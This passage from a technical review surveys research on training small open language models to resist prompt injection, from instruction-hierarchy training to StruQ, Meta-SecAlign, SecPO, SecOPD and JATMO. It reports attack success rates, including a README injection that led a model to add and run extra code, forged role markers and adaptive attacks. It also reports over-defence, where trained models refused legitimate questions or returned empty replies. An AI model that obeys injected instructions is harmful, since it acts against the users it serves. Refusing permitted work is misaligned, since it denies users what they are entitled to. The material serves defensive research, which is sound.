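The last column is a calculation from the two before "tasks broken". If every attempt on the trained model had the same 0.4% chance and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

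$$1-(1-0.004)^{52.4}\approx 0.19.$$

The attackers actually broke 11.7% of tasks, so the successes were more concentrated than this assumes. A success rate of 0.4% per attempt would give an average of about 0.2 successes per task. Some tasks seem to have been much easier to break than others. People also made different numbers of attempts, and extra attempts on one task add less to the share of tasks broken than the same number spread over several.

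An attacker can keep trying, so even a 0.4% success rate gives them an even chance of succeeding within 173 independent attempts. Because difficulty varies, a weak rule would fail much sooner and a strong one might hold for thousands of attempts, and the shop can't tell in advance which kind protects its code. More attackers also raise the risk. If "tasks" here means one person's work on one combination, as seems likely from the numbers, 17 people with an 11.7% chance each would have an 88% chance of at least one success. That again assumes independence, so the true figure is probably lower. But once one person finds wording that works, everybody else can copy it.

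The training still made attacks much harder. People made more attempts against the trained model and broke about a third as many tasks. But persistence still helped attackers. Guo and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against a fixed copy of the trained GPT-5-Mini. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed throughout its training, more slowly when the monitor was on. This experiment better matches the threat to an open model, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power could run it themselves.

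### What gpt-oss-20b learned

OpenAI published the IH-Challenge tasks and grading programs, so anyone can train an open model on them. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published results for a small open model trained this way.

But OpenAI did give hierarchy training to its own open models. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company collected examples in which messages from different roles conflicted and trained the models to follow the higher-ranked one. The smaller model has 20.9 billion parameters and can run with 16 gigabytes of memory. The table shows how often both models and o4-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, resisted the attack, as a share of trials.

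| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction of the exact system prompt | 88.1% | 83.2% | 99.3% |
| Hijacking (saying a forbidden phrase) | 63.9% | 78.0% | 91.7% |
| Forbidden phrase, rule in system message | 79.3% | 91.2% | 93.7% |
| Forbidden phrase, rule in developer message | 66.1% | 90.9% | 91.2% |
| Password, rule in system message | 94.7% | 96.5% | 98.2% |
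| Password, rule in developer message | 94.6% | 100.0% | 94.7% |

gpt-oss-20b revealed its system prompt in 11.9% of trials, compared with 0.7% for o4-mini. In the hijacking test, gpt-oss-20b failed 36.1% of the time and o4-mini 8.3%. gpt-oss-20b also protected a phrase less well when the rule was in the developer message, where most applications would put it. Its result for passwords was better, at 94.6%, but roughly one attack in 19 still worked.

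Size can't be the whole explanation, because gpt-oss-120b was worse at resisting extraction than gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI wrote that more research was needed to understand why its open models generally did worse than o4-mini. Both open models were about as good as o4-mini at resisting known jailbreaks, so training a model to refuse harmful requests evidently doesn't ensure that it will enforce a developer's harmless but important rule. OpenAI noted that developers who need more protection can fine-tune the open models further.

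### Reinforcement learning on models of 4 to 35 billion parameters

Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, tried that kind of further training on several open models that can write out their reasoning before replying. They started with tasks in which a program can check whether the reply obeys a format rule, and put the rule in the system message and the task in the user message. A language model then rewrote half of the 7,192 user messages to conflict with the rule. In one example, the system message requires at least eight highlighted sections, and the rewritten user message asks for a reply without special formatting. The original program can still check the replies, because the right reply still obeys the system message.

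In both training and testing, the models also received a written reminder to think about how the two messages relate and to put the system message first. The table shows results before and after training, with this reminder present both times. The middle column is the score on IHEval's conflict cases, where higher is better. The last column is how often injections from TensorTrust succeeded, where lower is better. For the TensorTrust test, the system message also contained general safety rules.

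| Model | IHEval conflicts, before and after | Injection success, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.0% → 38.3% | 39.5% → 57.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.3% → 57.2% | 54.8% → 46.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% → 63.5% | 49.1% → 32.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 47.8% → 66.0% | 50.3% → 36.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 91.0% → 92.5% | 11.8% → 6.8% |

Training helped all five models handle conflicting instructions and made four of them harder to inject. But about a third of the injections still worked on Qwen3-8B, and almost half on Qwen3-4B. Players of the game had written those attacks long before, so they weren't aimed at the trained models. Zheng and colleagues say their method still needs testing against automated attacks.

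Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model built mainly for mathematics, became easier to inject after training. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. On the same test, the model's rate of proper responses to legitimate input rose from 33.3% to 71.7%. It may have resisted many injections before training simply because it was bad at following the test's instructions, and become easier to inject as it got better at following them, including the attacker's.

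After training only on tasks without conflicts, Qwen3-8B scored 54.0% on IHEval's conflict cases, compared with 46.5% before training and 63.5% after training on the full data. So nearly half of the gain came from practice at following rules in the system message, and the conflicts added the rest. Training with random rewards produced no gain. The improvement also carried over to longer conversations, although every training example had only one turn. On IHEval's multi-turn conflicts, the score rose from 40.6% to 84.5%.

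Supervised fine-tuning did slightly better than reinforcement learning on conflict cases and injections but reduced general ability, so Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning is better depends on which matters more. They fine-tuned the same model on 60,000 replies written by gpt-oss-120b, using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights to reduce computation. The fine-tuned model scored 66.4% on the conflict cases and let through 31.2% of injections. On a mathematics test, it scored 85.8%, against 94.2% for the model trained by reinforcement learning and 93.4% for the original with the reminder.

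In these experiments, writing the hierarchy into the prompt also helped some models, which complicates the earlier finding that it does little. IHEval also found little effect, according to Zeng and colleagues. In the new experiments, the reminder alone raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 71.1% to 91.0% on the conflict cases, far more than training then added. It raised Qwen3-8B from 34.8% to 46.5% and did nothing for Phi-4-mini-reasoning. A reminder probably doesn't help much unless the model is good at reasoning about the two messages.

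Prompting may still achieve very little for an older model that doesn't reason before it replies. *IHDec* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B scored 13.3% on multi-turn conflicts with prompting, 12.6% with the role vectors of Wu and colleagues, and 50.7% with a method that adjusts the model's choice of words as it writes.

### Learning from pairs of text-processing tasks

In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) divide a request into goals (what to do) and constraints (how to do it). They noticed that two earlier training datasets, IH-Challenge and a similar one from NVIDIA, contain conflicts between two constraints or between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals.

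The researchers wrote pairs of instructions that each treat the other as text to process. For example, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user's message tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The right reply is the user's message, unchanged, inside the tags, and the wrong reply is the system message with its case swapped. The 99 instructions form $99\times98=9{,}702$ ordered pairs, and 9,544 remained after the researchers removed pairs with empty or identical answers. Python programs computed both replies, so no person or model had to judge which was right.

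They then used direct preference optimization, a form of preference training that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\,]\big)\right],\qquad r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $y^+$ is the right reply to the input $x$ and $y^-$ is the wrong one. The model being trained gives a reply probability $\pi_\theta$, and a frozen copy of the original model gives it probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so $r$ is positive if training has made the reply more likely. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, set to 0.1 here, controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the original. The loss falls as the right reply becomes more likely relative to the wrong one.

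Every pair in this data also appears with the two roles swapped, a useful property that Chen and colleagues don't stress. An instruction that the model must obey in one example is text for it to process in another, so the model can't succeed by learning what an attack looks like, as Ye and colleagues feared models do. It has to use the role tags or the order of the messages, which works because the system message always comes first.

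The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B-it and tested them on four benchmarks with different conflicts, including injections in tool results. They report "conflict resistance", a model's score with a conflict divided by its score without one. It rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B-it. In one case, a file in a software project contained an instruction to run an installer. The original Qwen3.5-9B tried to run it, while the trained one summarised the project and asked first. Adding the new pairs to 6,306 examples from NVIDIA's collection raised resistance by 18.0 and 10.5 points respectively, compared with training on those examples alone.

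Conflict resistance is a model's score with a conflict divided by its score without one, so a model that scores 45% and 50% has the same resistance, 90%, as one that scores 81% and 90%. In a few cases resistance exceeded 100%, meaning that the model did better with a conflict than without. Chen and colleagues regard this as over-defence and say that training should include examples without conflicts. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed little, rising by 1.7 points for Qwen3.5-9B and falling by 1.1 for Gemma4-12B-it. Chen and colleagues didn't test attacks adapted to the trained models.

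*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a test that would catch over-defence more directly. The test pairs each conflict with a version that differs only in having harmless text in place of the attack. A third version removes the markers between roles to show how much a model depends on them.

### Open models released in 2026

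Chen and colleagues also ran their conflicts on several recent open models without the new training. Qwen3.5-9B gave exactly the right reply in 19.8% of cases and Gemma4-12B-it in 42.3%. Larger models from the same makers did no better. Qwen3.6-27B scored 9.7% and Gemma4-31B-it scored 39.2%.

These figures reflect accuracy as well as obedience, because a single wrong character counts as a failure. Among the replies that matched neither task's correct output, Qwen3.6-27B had chosen the right task but carried it out wrongly in 97.5% of cases. Qwen3.5-9B had done the same in 80.8%, and had prioritized the wrong instruction in another 12.4%.

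Gemma4-12B-it, by contrast, failed in about 5,500 cases, but only 3,272 of its replies matched neither output. If both counts cover the same cases, it must have done the user's task perfectly about 2,200 times, nearly a quarter of all the conflicts. Those are real failures to rank the system message first, and the breakdown of errors leaves them out.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) used conflicts between system and user messages over format, wording and style, which a program can check more leniently. Of its eight models, some tended to follow the system message, some tended to follow the user, and for the rest the role made no difference. Within the Gemma 4 family, the tendency to follow the system message grew with model size. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, and its hidden states showed which message it would follow. Shifting those states raised the rate at which it obeyed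 the system message from 13.2% to 53.0% on a set of four conflicts.

A model that ranks the system message above the user does not necessarily rank the user above a tool. McCauley and colleagues tested 32 model configurations, large and small, on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. On average, the models obeyed the system message over the user 84.6% of the time, but the user over an instruction in a tool result only 69.6% of the time. Some models that did well on the first kind of conflict did badly on the second. Adding a system-prompt warning about tool results helped some models, depending on how the injected instruction arrived.

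Several models were also better at refusing an unauthorised action, such as a purchase, than at ignoring an instruction to change the language or the facts of a reply. The request for the courier's poem belongs with the second kind, since following it would only add text.

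## Training small open models to ignore instructions in data

The courier firm has no authority over the shop's assistant, so the model doesn't need to rank the line about the poem in the firm's letter. It could follow a simpler rule than a hierarchy and use the letter as material without carrying out any instruction in it, however reasonable. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, some working with Meta, have trained open models on this rule with three successive methods, StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign. Sizhe Chen is first author on all three papers and also worked on two successors from 2026, SecPO and SecOPD. Most of the evidence therefore comes from one group testing its own defences, though often with attacks that other people designed.

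### A separate channel for data

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, tried to give language models something like the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection. The application passes the prompt and the data separately to a small program called the front end, which joins them with reserved tokens and deletes anything in the data that could be mistaken for those tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned base models, which had learned only to predict text, on a mixture of ordinary instructions and examples where the data contained an extra instruction and the target reply ignored it.

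On models from the Llama and Mistral families, every handwritten attack succeeded less than 2% of the time. The success rate of an attack in which a language model writes and refines the injected text fell from 97% to 9% on Llama. The success rate of a gradient-based attack fell only from 97% to 58%.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, thought the weakness lay in what StruQ's training left out. Its loss is

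$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}}=-\log p(y_w\mid x),$$

where $x$ is an input with an injection in it and $y_w$ is the right reply. This rewards the model for making the right reply likelier. For a classifier that can answer only "cat" or "dog", that would be enough, since making one answer likelier makes the other less likely. But a language model has an enormous number of possible replies, so training can raise the probability of a plain summary while hardly lowering that of the poem. SecAlign therefore also shows the model the reply that the attacker wants and trains it to avoid that reply. In tests on five models, handwritten attacks never succeeded, and optimised ones mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time. The strongest attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded 8% of the time.

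### Building one training example

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, kept this idea and changed how they built the examples. They added a new role called "input" to the chat template, for text that the model should never obey. One of their examples looks like this:

| Part | Where it goes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted task | User message | Give a recipe for the dish named |
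| Data | Input message | Omelette |
| Injected task | Input message, before or after the data | A question about the origins of yoga |
| Preferred answer | Reply to train towards | A recipe for an omelette |
| Rejected answer | Reply to train away from | An account of the origins of yoga |

The trusted task and its data come from a public collection of instructions, and the injected task is another entry picked at random from the same collection. Before its training starts, the model itself writes both the preferred and the rejected answer. The researchers get the preferred answer by giving the model the trusted task and data without the injection, and the rejected answer by giving it only the injected task. Neither answer requires the model to resist an attack, so even an undefended model can produce the answers for its own training, and nobody has to write or grade them by hand.

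In about a tenth of the examples, the data also contains a fake reply to the trusted task before the injected question, as if the conversation had moved on. The full set has 19,157 pairs. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on it takes less than half an hour with eight data-centre GPUs.

### The loss in numbers

The training uses direct preference optimization, the method that Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues used for their pairs of text-processing tasks. It depends on a single number for each pair, the margin $m$:

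$$m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\beta m)=\log\left(1+e^{-\beta m}\right).$$

Here $y_w$ is the omelette recipe and $y_l$ is the account of yoga. As before, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen original. The margin measures how far training has moved the model towards the recipe and away from the yoga account.

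When training starts, the two models are identical, so $m=0$ and the loss is $\log 2\approx0.693$. Meta-SecAlign sets $\beta$ to 0.1, so a margin of 10 gives a loss of $\log(1+e^{-1})\approx0.313$ and a margin of 50 gives about 0.007. If training moved the margin the wrong way, to −10, the loss would be 1.313.

A margin of 10 means that the recipe has become about 22,000 times more likely, relative to the yoga answer, than it was originally. A small change per token can produce this, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In a recipe of 100 tokens, making each token about 10% more likely would be enough.

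The loss also flattens as the margin grows. Its slope is 0.05 at a margin of 0, 0.027 at 10 and 0.0007 at 50, so pairs that training has already pushed far apart have little further effect on the model. The 2026 work found a problem with this.

### A model that ignored whatever came last

SecAlign's training examples always put the injected task at the end of the data. When the researchers applied this method to Llama-3.3-70B, the model became secure but nearly useless as an agent. They tested it on AgentDojo, a set of 97 user tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office software. In one case, the system message listed rules for using tools, and the user asked the model to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment. The model returned an empty reply because it had learned to ignore the last instruction, which here came from the user.

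Meta-SecAlign makes two fixes. It puts about half of the injected tasks at the beginning of the data, and it trains on the model's own answers instead of those that came with the instruction collection. The table shows results for the 70B model trained with both fixes. An attack on AgentDojo counts as successful if the agent makes the attacker's tool call.

| Training of Llama-3.3-70B | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo ASR | SEP ASR |
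|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 14.7% | 99.7% |
| Own answers, injection mostly at the end | 15.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Own answers, random position | 84.5% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| Answers from an old OpenAI model, random position | 15.5% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Answers from GPT-5, random position | 57.7% | 7.7% | 36.2% |

Using a random position raised utility from 15.5% to 84.5% and left the SEP result unchanged. The two attack success rates of zero on AgentDojo are weak evidence of resistance to injection, because a model that often makes no tool calls will often miss the attacker's call too.

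Oddly, the repaired model did much better than the original. Chen and colleagues found that the original often restarted its work in a loop or produced tool calls that couldn't run, and that training happened to remove both faults. They don't know why, and the other models they trained didn't improve in this way.

The training answers mattered as much as the position. GPT-5 writes better answers than a 70B model, but training on GPT-5's answers left the trained model far easier to inject. Chen and colleagues think that when a model is trained on another model's answers, much of the training goes toward matching a new style. The rejected answers may also help less, because they steer the model away from replies it was never likely to write.

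A model trained on injections at the start or end of a document could still learn to ignore instructions only in those places. To check this, the researchers had another model insert between two and ten versions of an injected instruction into the middle of each of 11,000 news articles. These injections succeeded in 52.9% of cases against the original 70B model and in none against the trained one. The researchers also asked both models to paraphrase commands without carrying them out. The trained model did this correctly 78.9% of the time and the original 19.8%, so the training hadn't simply taught it to ignore all commands. Both checks used the 70B model, and a small one might not do as well.

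Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), who are outside the Berkeley group, found similar position effects in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*. They put two harmless exam questions into one prompt and counted how often the model refused each. On general-knowledge questions, Llama-3 with StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90%. With SecAlign, it refused the first 3.5% of the time and the second 34%. Mistral with SecAlign refused the first 1.1% of the time and the second 89.6%. Without either defense, neither model refused more than 4% of the questions in either position.

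How bad this is depends on whether the second question was part of the data or a trusted instruction. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore questions in the data, so if the second question was there, the model behaved as intended. If both questions were trusted instructions, this is the same shortcut that produced the empty reply. Li and colleagues tested the two older methods, so their results don't show whether Meta-SecAlign's repairs work.

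They also report that adding a word common in attacks, such as "override", raises false refusals by up to 50% in separate filter programs that screen a prompt before the model sees it. The trained models refused prompts with such words at most 12.4 percentage points more often than their untrained versions did, and Mistral with SecAlign refused none.

### Results for models of 4 and 8 billion parameters

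The smallest model that Chen and colleagues trained with Meta-SecAlign was Qwen3-4B.

| Measure for Qwen3-4B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm ASR | 100% | 1.0% |
| SEP ASR | 97.3% | 5.8% |
| TaskTracker ASR | 13.9% | 0.2% |
| AgentDojo ASR | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.7% | 70.6% |
| Quality of replies (AlpacaEval2) | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| AgentDojo utility | 43.3% | 42.3% |

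No utility score fell by more than 2.4 points, including those not in the table. This is a very good result against static attacks for a method that trains in minutes and doesn't slow the model down afterwards.

The two headline figures measure slightly different things. AlpacaFarm has 208 examples, and each injection tells the model to print a particular word. The researchers tried six standard ways of wording the attack and counted it as successful if any of them made the model begin its reply with that word. A model that did its original task and then printed the word would have been counted as safe. SEP counts partial compliance as a failure, so the 5.8% is the better guide to what would happen to the shop's summary.

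The researchers also tested Llama-3.1-8B on the AlpacaFarm examples with an adaptive attack, which uses gradients to search for the most effective string of tokens to add after the injected instruction. The attack succeeded in 87.0% of cases against the original model, 28.8% with SecAlign and 20.7% with Meta-SecAlign. Most utility scores hardly changed, but the score on difficult science questions fell from 31.3% to 28.3%.

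The fall from 87.0% to 20.7% depended heavily on the attack, so it does not show solid protection against a determined attacker who has the model's weights.

### SecPO: training against stronger attacks

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of model, Llama-3.1-8B with Meta-SecAlign, against newer attacks that need only the model's replies. Static attacks on SEP succeeded 1.8% of the time, while the newer attacks succeeded 84.6% to 95.1% of the time. In two of the newer attacks, a language model proposes an injection, gets feedback on how well it worked and tries again, up to 800 times per example. The third, PISmith, trains a separate 4-billion-parameter attacker for each defended model and gives it ten tries.

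The researchers blame two things. One is that Meta-SecAlign trains only on simple, fixed injections. The other is the margin $m$, which compares the model in training with the original model *on the attacked input*, where the original behaves badly. SecPO instead shows the original the clean input, without the injection:

$$m_{\text{SecPO}}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x_{\text{clean}})}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x_{\text{clean}})}.$$

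As a made-up example, suppose the log of the ratio between the recipe's probability and the yoga answer's is +60 for the original model on the clean input and −20 on the attacked one. The old margin starts at 0. Once training has raised the log ratio on the attacked input to +30, the old margin is 50 and the loss is 0.007, so training has almost stopped, even though the log ratio is still below the original model's +60 on the clean input. SecPO's margin starts at −80, with a loss of 8. At +30 its margin is still −30 and the loss is about 3, so training continues to raise the log ratio. Pairs in which the injection hardly affected the original model get no such extra training signal.

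On Llama-3.1-8B, with the same data in the same order, the old loss lowered the average log-probability of the rejected answers to about −400, and SecPO lowered it to about −700.

To get harder examples, Chen and colleagues used adversarial training, attacking the model while it trained and training it on the attacks that worked. In each round for an example, one commercial model proposed eight injections, another scored the replies, and the best injection went into the next round. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the strongest injection became the training example. This took 18 hours on 16 data-centre GPUs. The table gives attack success rates on SEP for Llama-3.1-8B.

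| Attack | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | Adversarial training, old loss | Adversarial training, SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search, 800 tries | 100% | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Tree search, 800 tries | 100% | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| PISmith, 10 tries | 98.7% | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the harder examples, and the new loss then cut the remaining failures by more than half. Average utility on six tests was 46.9% with no defence and 47.5% with the full method. The researchers have published the injections they found, so others can train on them without repeating the search. Training on these data also protected a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B.

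This is the best result so far for a small open model against attackers who keep trying, but attacks still succeeded on about one example in eight within 800 tries. An attacker could realistically make that many tries against an open model, because he can test injections on his own copy and send only the one that worked. The tests assume that he knows the developer's prompt. They mostly leave out attacks that use the weights directly, because these tend to produce gibberish that a filter can catch, but Chen and colleagues report better resistance to two such attacks, including the gradient-based one.

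The attacks that still worked on the 27B model often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In one case, a project's README file said that the tests would pass only if someone added and ran extra code with a weak hash function. The model made the fix the user had asked for, but also added and ran the extra code. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on a large set of agent tasks, the model also completed the user's task.

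### SecOPD: feedback on each token

Preference pairs have no place for a reply of that kind. It isn't the preferred answer, since it contains the attacker's addition, and it isn't the rejected one, since it also does the job. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, score each token instead of the whole reply. The model in training writes a reply to an attacked input, and the frozen original then works out how likely it would have been to write each of those tokens if it had seen the clean input. The feedback for token $z_t$ is

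$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_t\mid x_{\text{clean}},z_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid x,z_{<t}),$$

where $z_{<t}$ stands for the reply up to that point.

Suppose the model summarises the courier's letter and then starts a poem. It gave one word in the summary a probability of 0.4, and the original gives that word 0.5. The feedback is $\log0.5-\log0.4\approx+0.22$, a slight encouragement. The model gave the first word of the poem a probability of 0.5, but the original, whose input doesn't mention a poem, gives it 0.0001, so the feedback is about −8.5. The method therefore rewards the summary and penalises the poem within the same reply. The penalty probably falls mainly on the start of the poem, since after a line or two even the original would give more verse a higher probability.

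Peng and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-27B, which is larger than the small models considered here. The PISmith attack succeeded on 94.0% of examples against the model trained with Meta-SecAlign, 61.2% against the one trained with a form of reinforcement learning that scores whole replies, and 9.0% against the one trained with SecOPD. Average utility stayed at 88.1%. In one example, the task was to explain biodiversity and the injection asked for an extra sentence about winter. The models trained with the other two methods did both, while the SecOPD model only explained biodiversity.

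However, when Chen and colleagues attacked the SecOPD model with the genetic search, the attack succeeded in 86.7% of examples. Retraining the model on SecPO's harder injections reduced this to 34.4%. A model can evidently resist one adaptive attack and fail against another, so the 9.0% is weak evidence of how well the model resists attackers in general.

Even the static results vary widely between papers. For Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign, SEP attack success is 6.4% in the Meta-SecAlign paper, 28.9% in the SecOPD paper and 2.9% in the SecPO paper. The papers judge success differently, but the SecOPD paper has a stricter rule for counting an attack as successful than the Meta-SecAlign paper does, so differences in training or set-up probably account for much of the gap. Single-digit rates from any one of these papers should be read with a wide margin of error.

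### Getting the letter into the right role

All of these methods assume an honest user, so they protect the shop's customer from the courier but don't stop the customer from attacking the shop. A customer who types a request for the refund code 7391 is using the user role, which the model is trained to obey. Direct injection is outside the scope of Meta-SecAlign, SecPO and SecOPD, so the shop would need hierarchy training or some other defence against it.

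The rule is also too strict for some honest requests. If a customer asks the assistant to follow the return instructions in the letter, a model that ignores every instruction in the letter can't help. Chen and colleagues describe it as an open problem to get a model to follow such instructions only when the user has authorised them.

Above all, the application has to put the letter in the input role, because the model doesn't work out for itself which text to trust. If the shop's program pastes the letter into the customer's message, the poem line gets the customer's authority, and the model hasn't been trained to ignore instructions there.

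A program on a personal computer can do this only if it accepts messages labelled "input" and uses the modified template that the researchers supply with their trained models. The standard templates for Llama and Qwen have no input role, so the researchers added one. In the Qwen version, the message header has "input" where "user" would normally be. If the program silently falls back on the standard template, or converts the unfamiliar role to "user", the protection is lost, and an ordinary conversation wouldn't reveal the problem. Labelling the letter as a tool result isn't a reliable substitute, because these models were trained to ignore instructions in "input" messages.

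The Meta-SecAlign results come from vLLM, a program for serving models on powerful GPUs. Chen and colleagues also used llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, to compress their SecPO version of Qwen3.6-27B to eight bits per parameter and run it on a single gaming graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. Static attacks on AgentDojo still never succeeded, so the method can work on a personal machine, at least with llama.cpp. These tests don't show whether more packaged programs, such as Ollama or LM Studio, pass the new role through. A developer can find out by printing the final text sent to the model and checking whether the letter has its own markers.

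In the local test, the undefended model also became harder to attack after compression, with the attack success rate falling from 26.9% to 11.2%. Either the compression or something else about the set-up changed how the model responded, so a model tested in a data centre may be easier or harder to attack on a desktop.

The program must also stop the courier from forging markers in his letter. If he types the characters that close an input message and open a user message, and the program turns them into real special tokens, the rest of his letter becomes a user message. StruQ's front end deletes such text. The later papers assume a well-written library will handle it, and on a local machine the owner has to make sure the library does.

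### JATMO: a model with only one task

Another method, JATMO (short for "Jack of all trades, master of one"), doesn't use roles. It takes a base model that has never learned to follow instructions and fine-tunes it for a single task. A model trained only to summarise letters, for example, needs no instruction in its input because it learned the task in training, so everything it receives is data. In theory, it should treat a request for a poem as more text to summarise. Chen and colleagues, in the StruQ paper, cite an attack success rate below 1% from JATMO's original tests.

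Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested this training against a stronger attack. They trained three small models to summarise sets of three product reviews, using 1,500 summaries written by GPT-3.5. They then attacked each model with injections that an automated system had mutated and recombined. Of these, 72 asked the model to add a particular word at the end and 72 asked for the current date. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same summaries; unlike the small models, it already followed instructions.

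| Model | Added the word | Gave a date | Overlap with reference summaries (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 13.8% | 5.6% | 0.29 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 26.4% | 23.6% | 0.43 |
| Llama-2-7B | 16.7% | 5.6% | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 0.88 |

The single-task models were much harder to inject than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but far from immune. Injections in other languages sometimes worked, and words associated with programming could make a model write code instead of a summary. Suri and McCrae suggest that training on web pages, many of which are tutorials or answers to questions, teaches base models to follow instructions to some extent.

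They also conclude that models which summarise better are easier to inject, but the evidence is thin. It comes from four models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo has an unfair advantage in the last column because GPT-3.5 wrote the reference summaries. GPT-3.5 Turbo also differs from the others in size and earlier training, so the comparison can't show how much of the other models' resistance came from JATMO. A fairer test would fine-tune the instruction-following version of Llama-2-7B on the same reviews.

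With a JATMO model, the shop couldn't put the letter in a trusted role by mistake, because the model has no such role. But the model would only summarise, so the customer couldn't ask it what the courier had said about compensation, and the shop would have to train another model for every other job.

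## How released small models compare with larger ones

Most people who run a model at home use it as the developer released it, and small open models in that state often do badly in injection tests. But a typical comparison is between a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 and a commercial model that is probably larger, often newer, and made by a company that trains against injection. Any of these differences could explain why the small model does worse.

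### Two effects of capability

One hypothesis is that more capable models are better at telling sources apart, such as a courier's letter and a customer's request, and at understanding why the developer's rules come first. If so, larger models should be harder to inject.

Another possible explanation is that a more capable model follows every instruction better, including injected ones. A model that writes good poems when its user requests them will also write a good one when the request is injected into a letter it is processing. Zverev and colleagues suspected something like this when Gemma-2B got a better separation score than Gemma-7B.

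Both effects may be real, in which case the result of a given test depends on which is stronger. They would have opposite effects on whether a model follows instructions hidden in data. When the system message and the user conflict, better instruction-following doesn't favor either one, because both messages contain instructions and the model gets better at following either.

### Conflicts between the system message and the user

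*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on nine tasks with 3,538 examples. Each task has three versions. In a task that asks the model to extract verbs from a passage, the reference version puts the instruction and the passage in a single user message. The aligned version moves the instruction to the system message. In the conflict version, the user also asks for a Spanish translation of the passage, and the model scores points only for the verbs.

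Llama-3.1-70B averaged 92.3 out of 100 in the reference version, 78.8 in the aligned version and 14.0 in the conflict version. Qwen2-72B fell from 87.6 in the reference version to 47.8 in the conflict version, and GPT-4o fell from 91.9 to 70.0. All three models did the tasks well in the reference version, so most of the loss came from the conflict.

Larger models did only slightly better. On average, the larger model in each family scored higher in all three versions, but in most families the aligned score improved more than the conflict score, so the gap between them widened. Claude 3 Haiku beat the larger Claude 3 Sonnet on five of the nine tasks. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B scored only 2.6 points below the 70B model.

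A newer small model can do better than an older large one. With a written reminder of the hierarchy and no extra training, Qwen3-8B scored 46.5%. That is close to the older Qwen2-72B's 47.8%, if Zheng and colleagues' average covers the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that a reminder raised the older Llama-3.1-70B's score only from 14.0% to 17.1%.

The models also responded to features of the text unrelated to an instruction's rank. In the verb task, the average score fell from 31.8 to 9.3 when the user's request for a translation became stricter, for example by ruling out any other output. Position had a larger effect. In two-turn conversations, the models averaged 59.5 when only the user's earlier message conflicted with the system message, and 17.7 when the latest message did too.

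In 61% of failures in the task category, which includes the verb task, the model did only what the user asked. It carried out both instructions in 9% of failures and blended them in another 10%, as when Claude 3 Sonnet listed the verbs in Spanish.

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler conflicts by combining 100 writing tasks with six pairs of opposite rules, such as "at least 300 words" and "less than 50 words". Each pair was tested with one rule in the system message and the other in the user message, and then with the two swapped, which gave $100\times6\times2=1{,}200$ tests. The table shows how often each model followed a single rule without a conflict, and how often it followed only the system message's rule under three layouts.

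| Model | No conflict | Rule in system message | Task repeated there too | System message insists on rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 6.6% | 10.8% |
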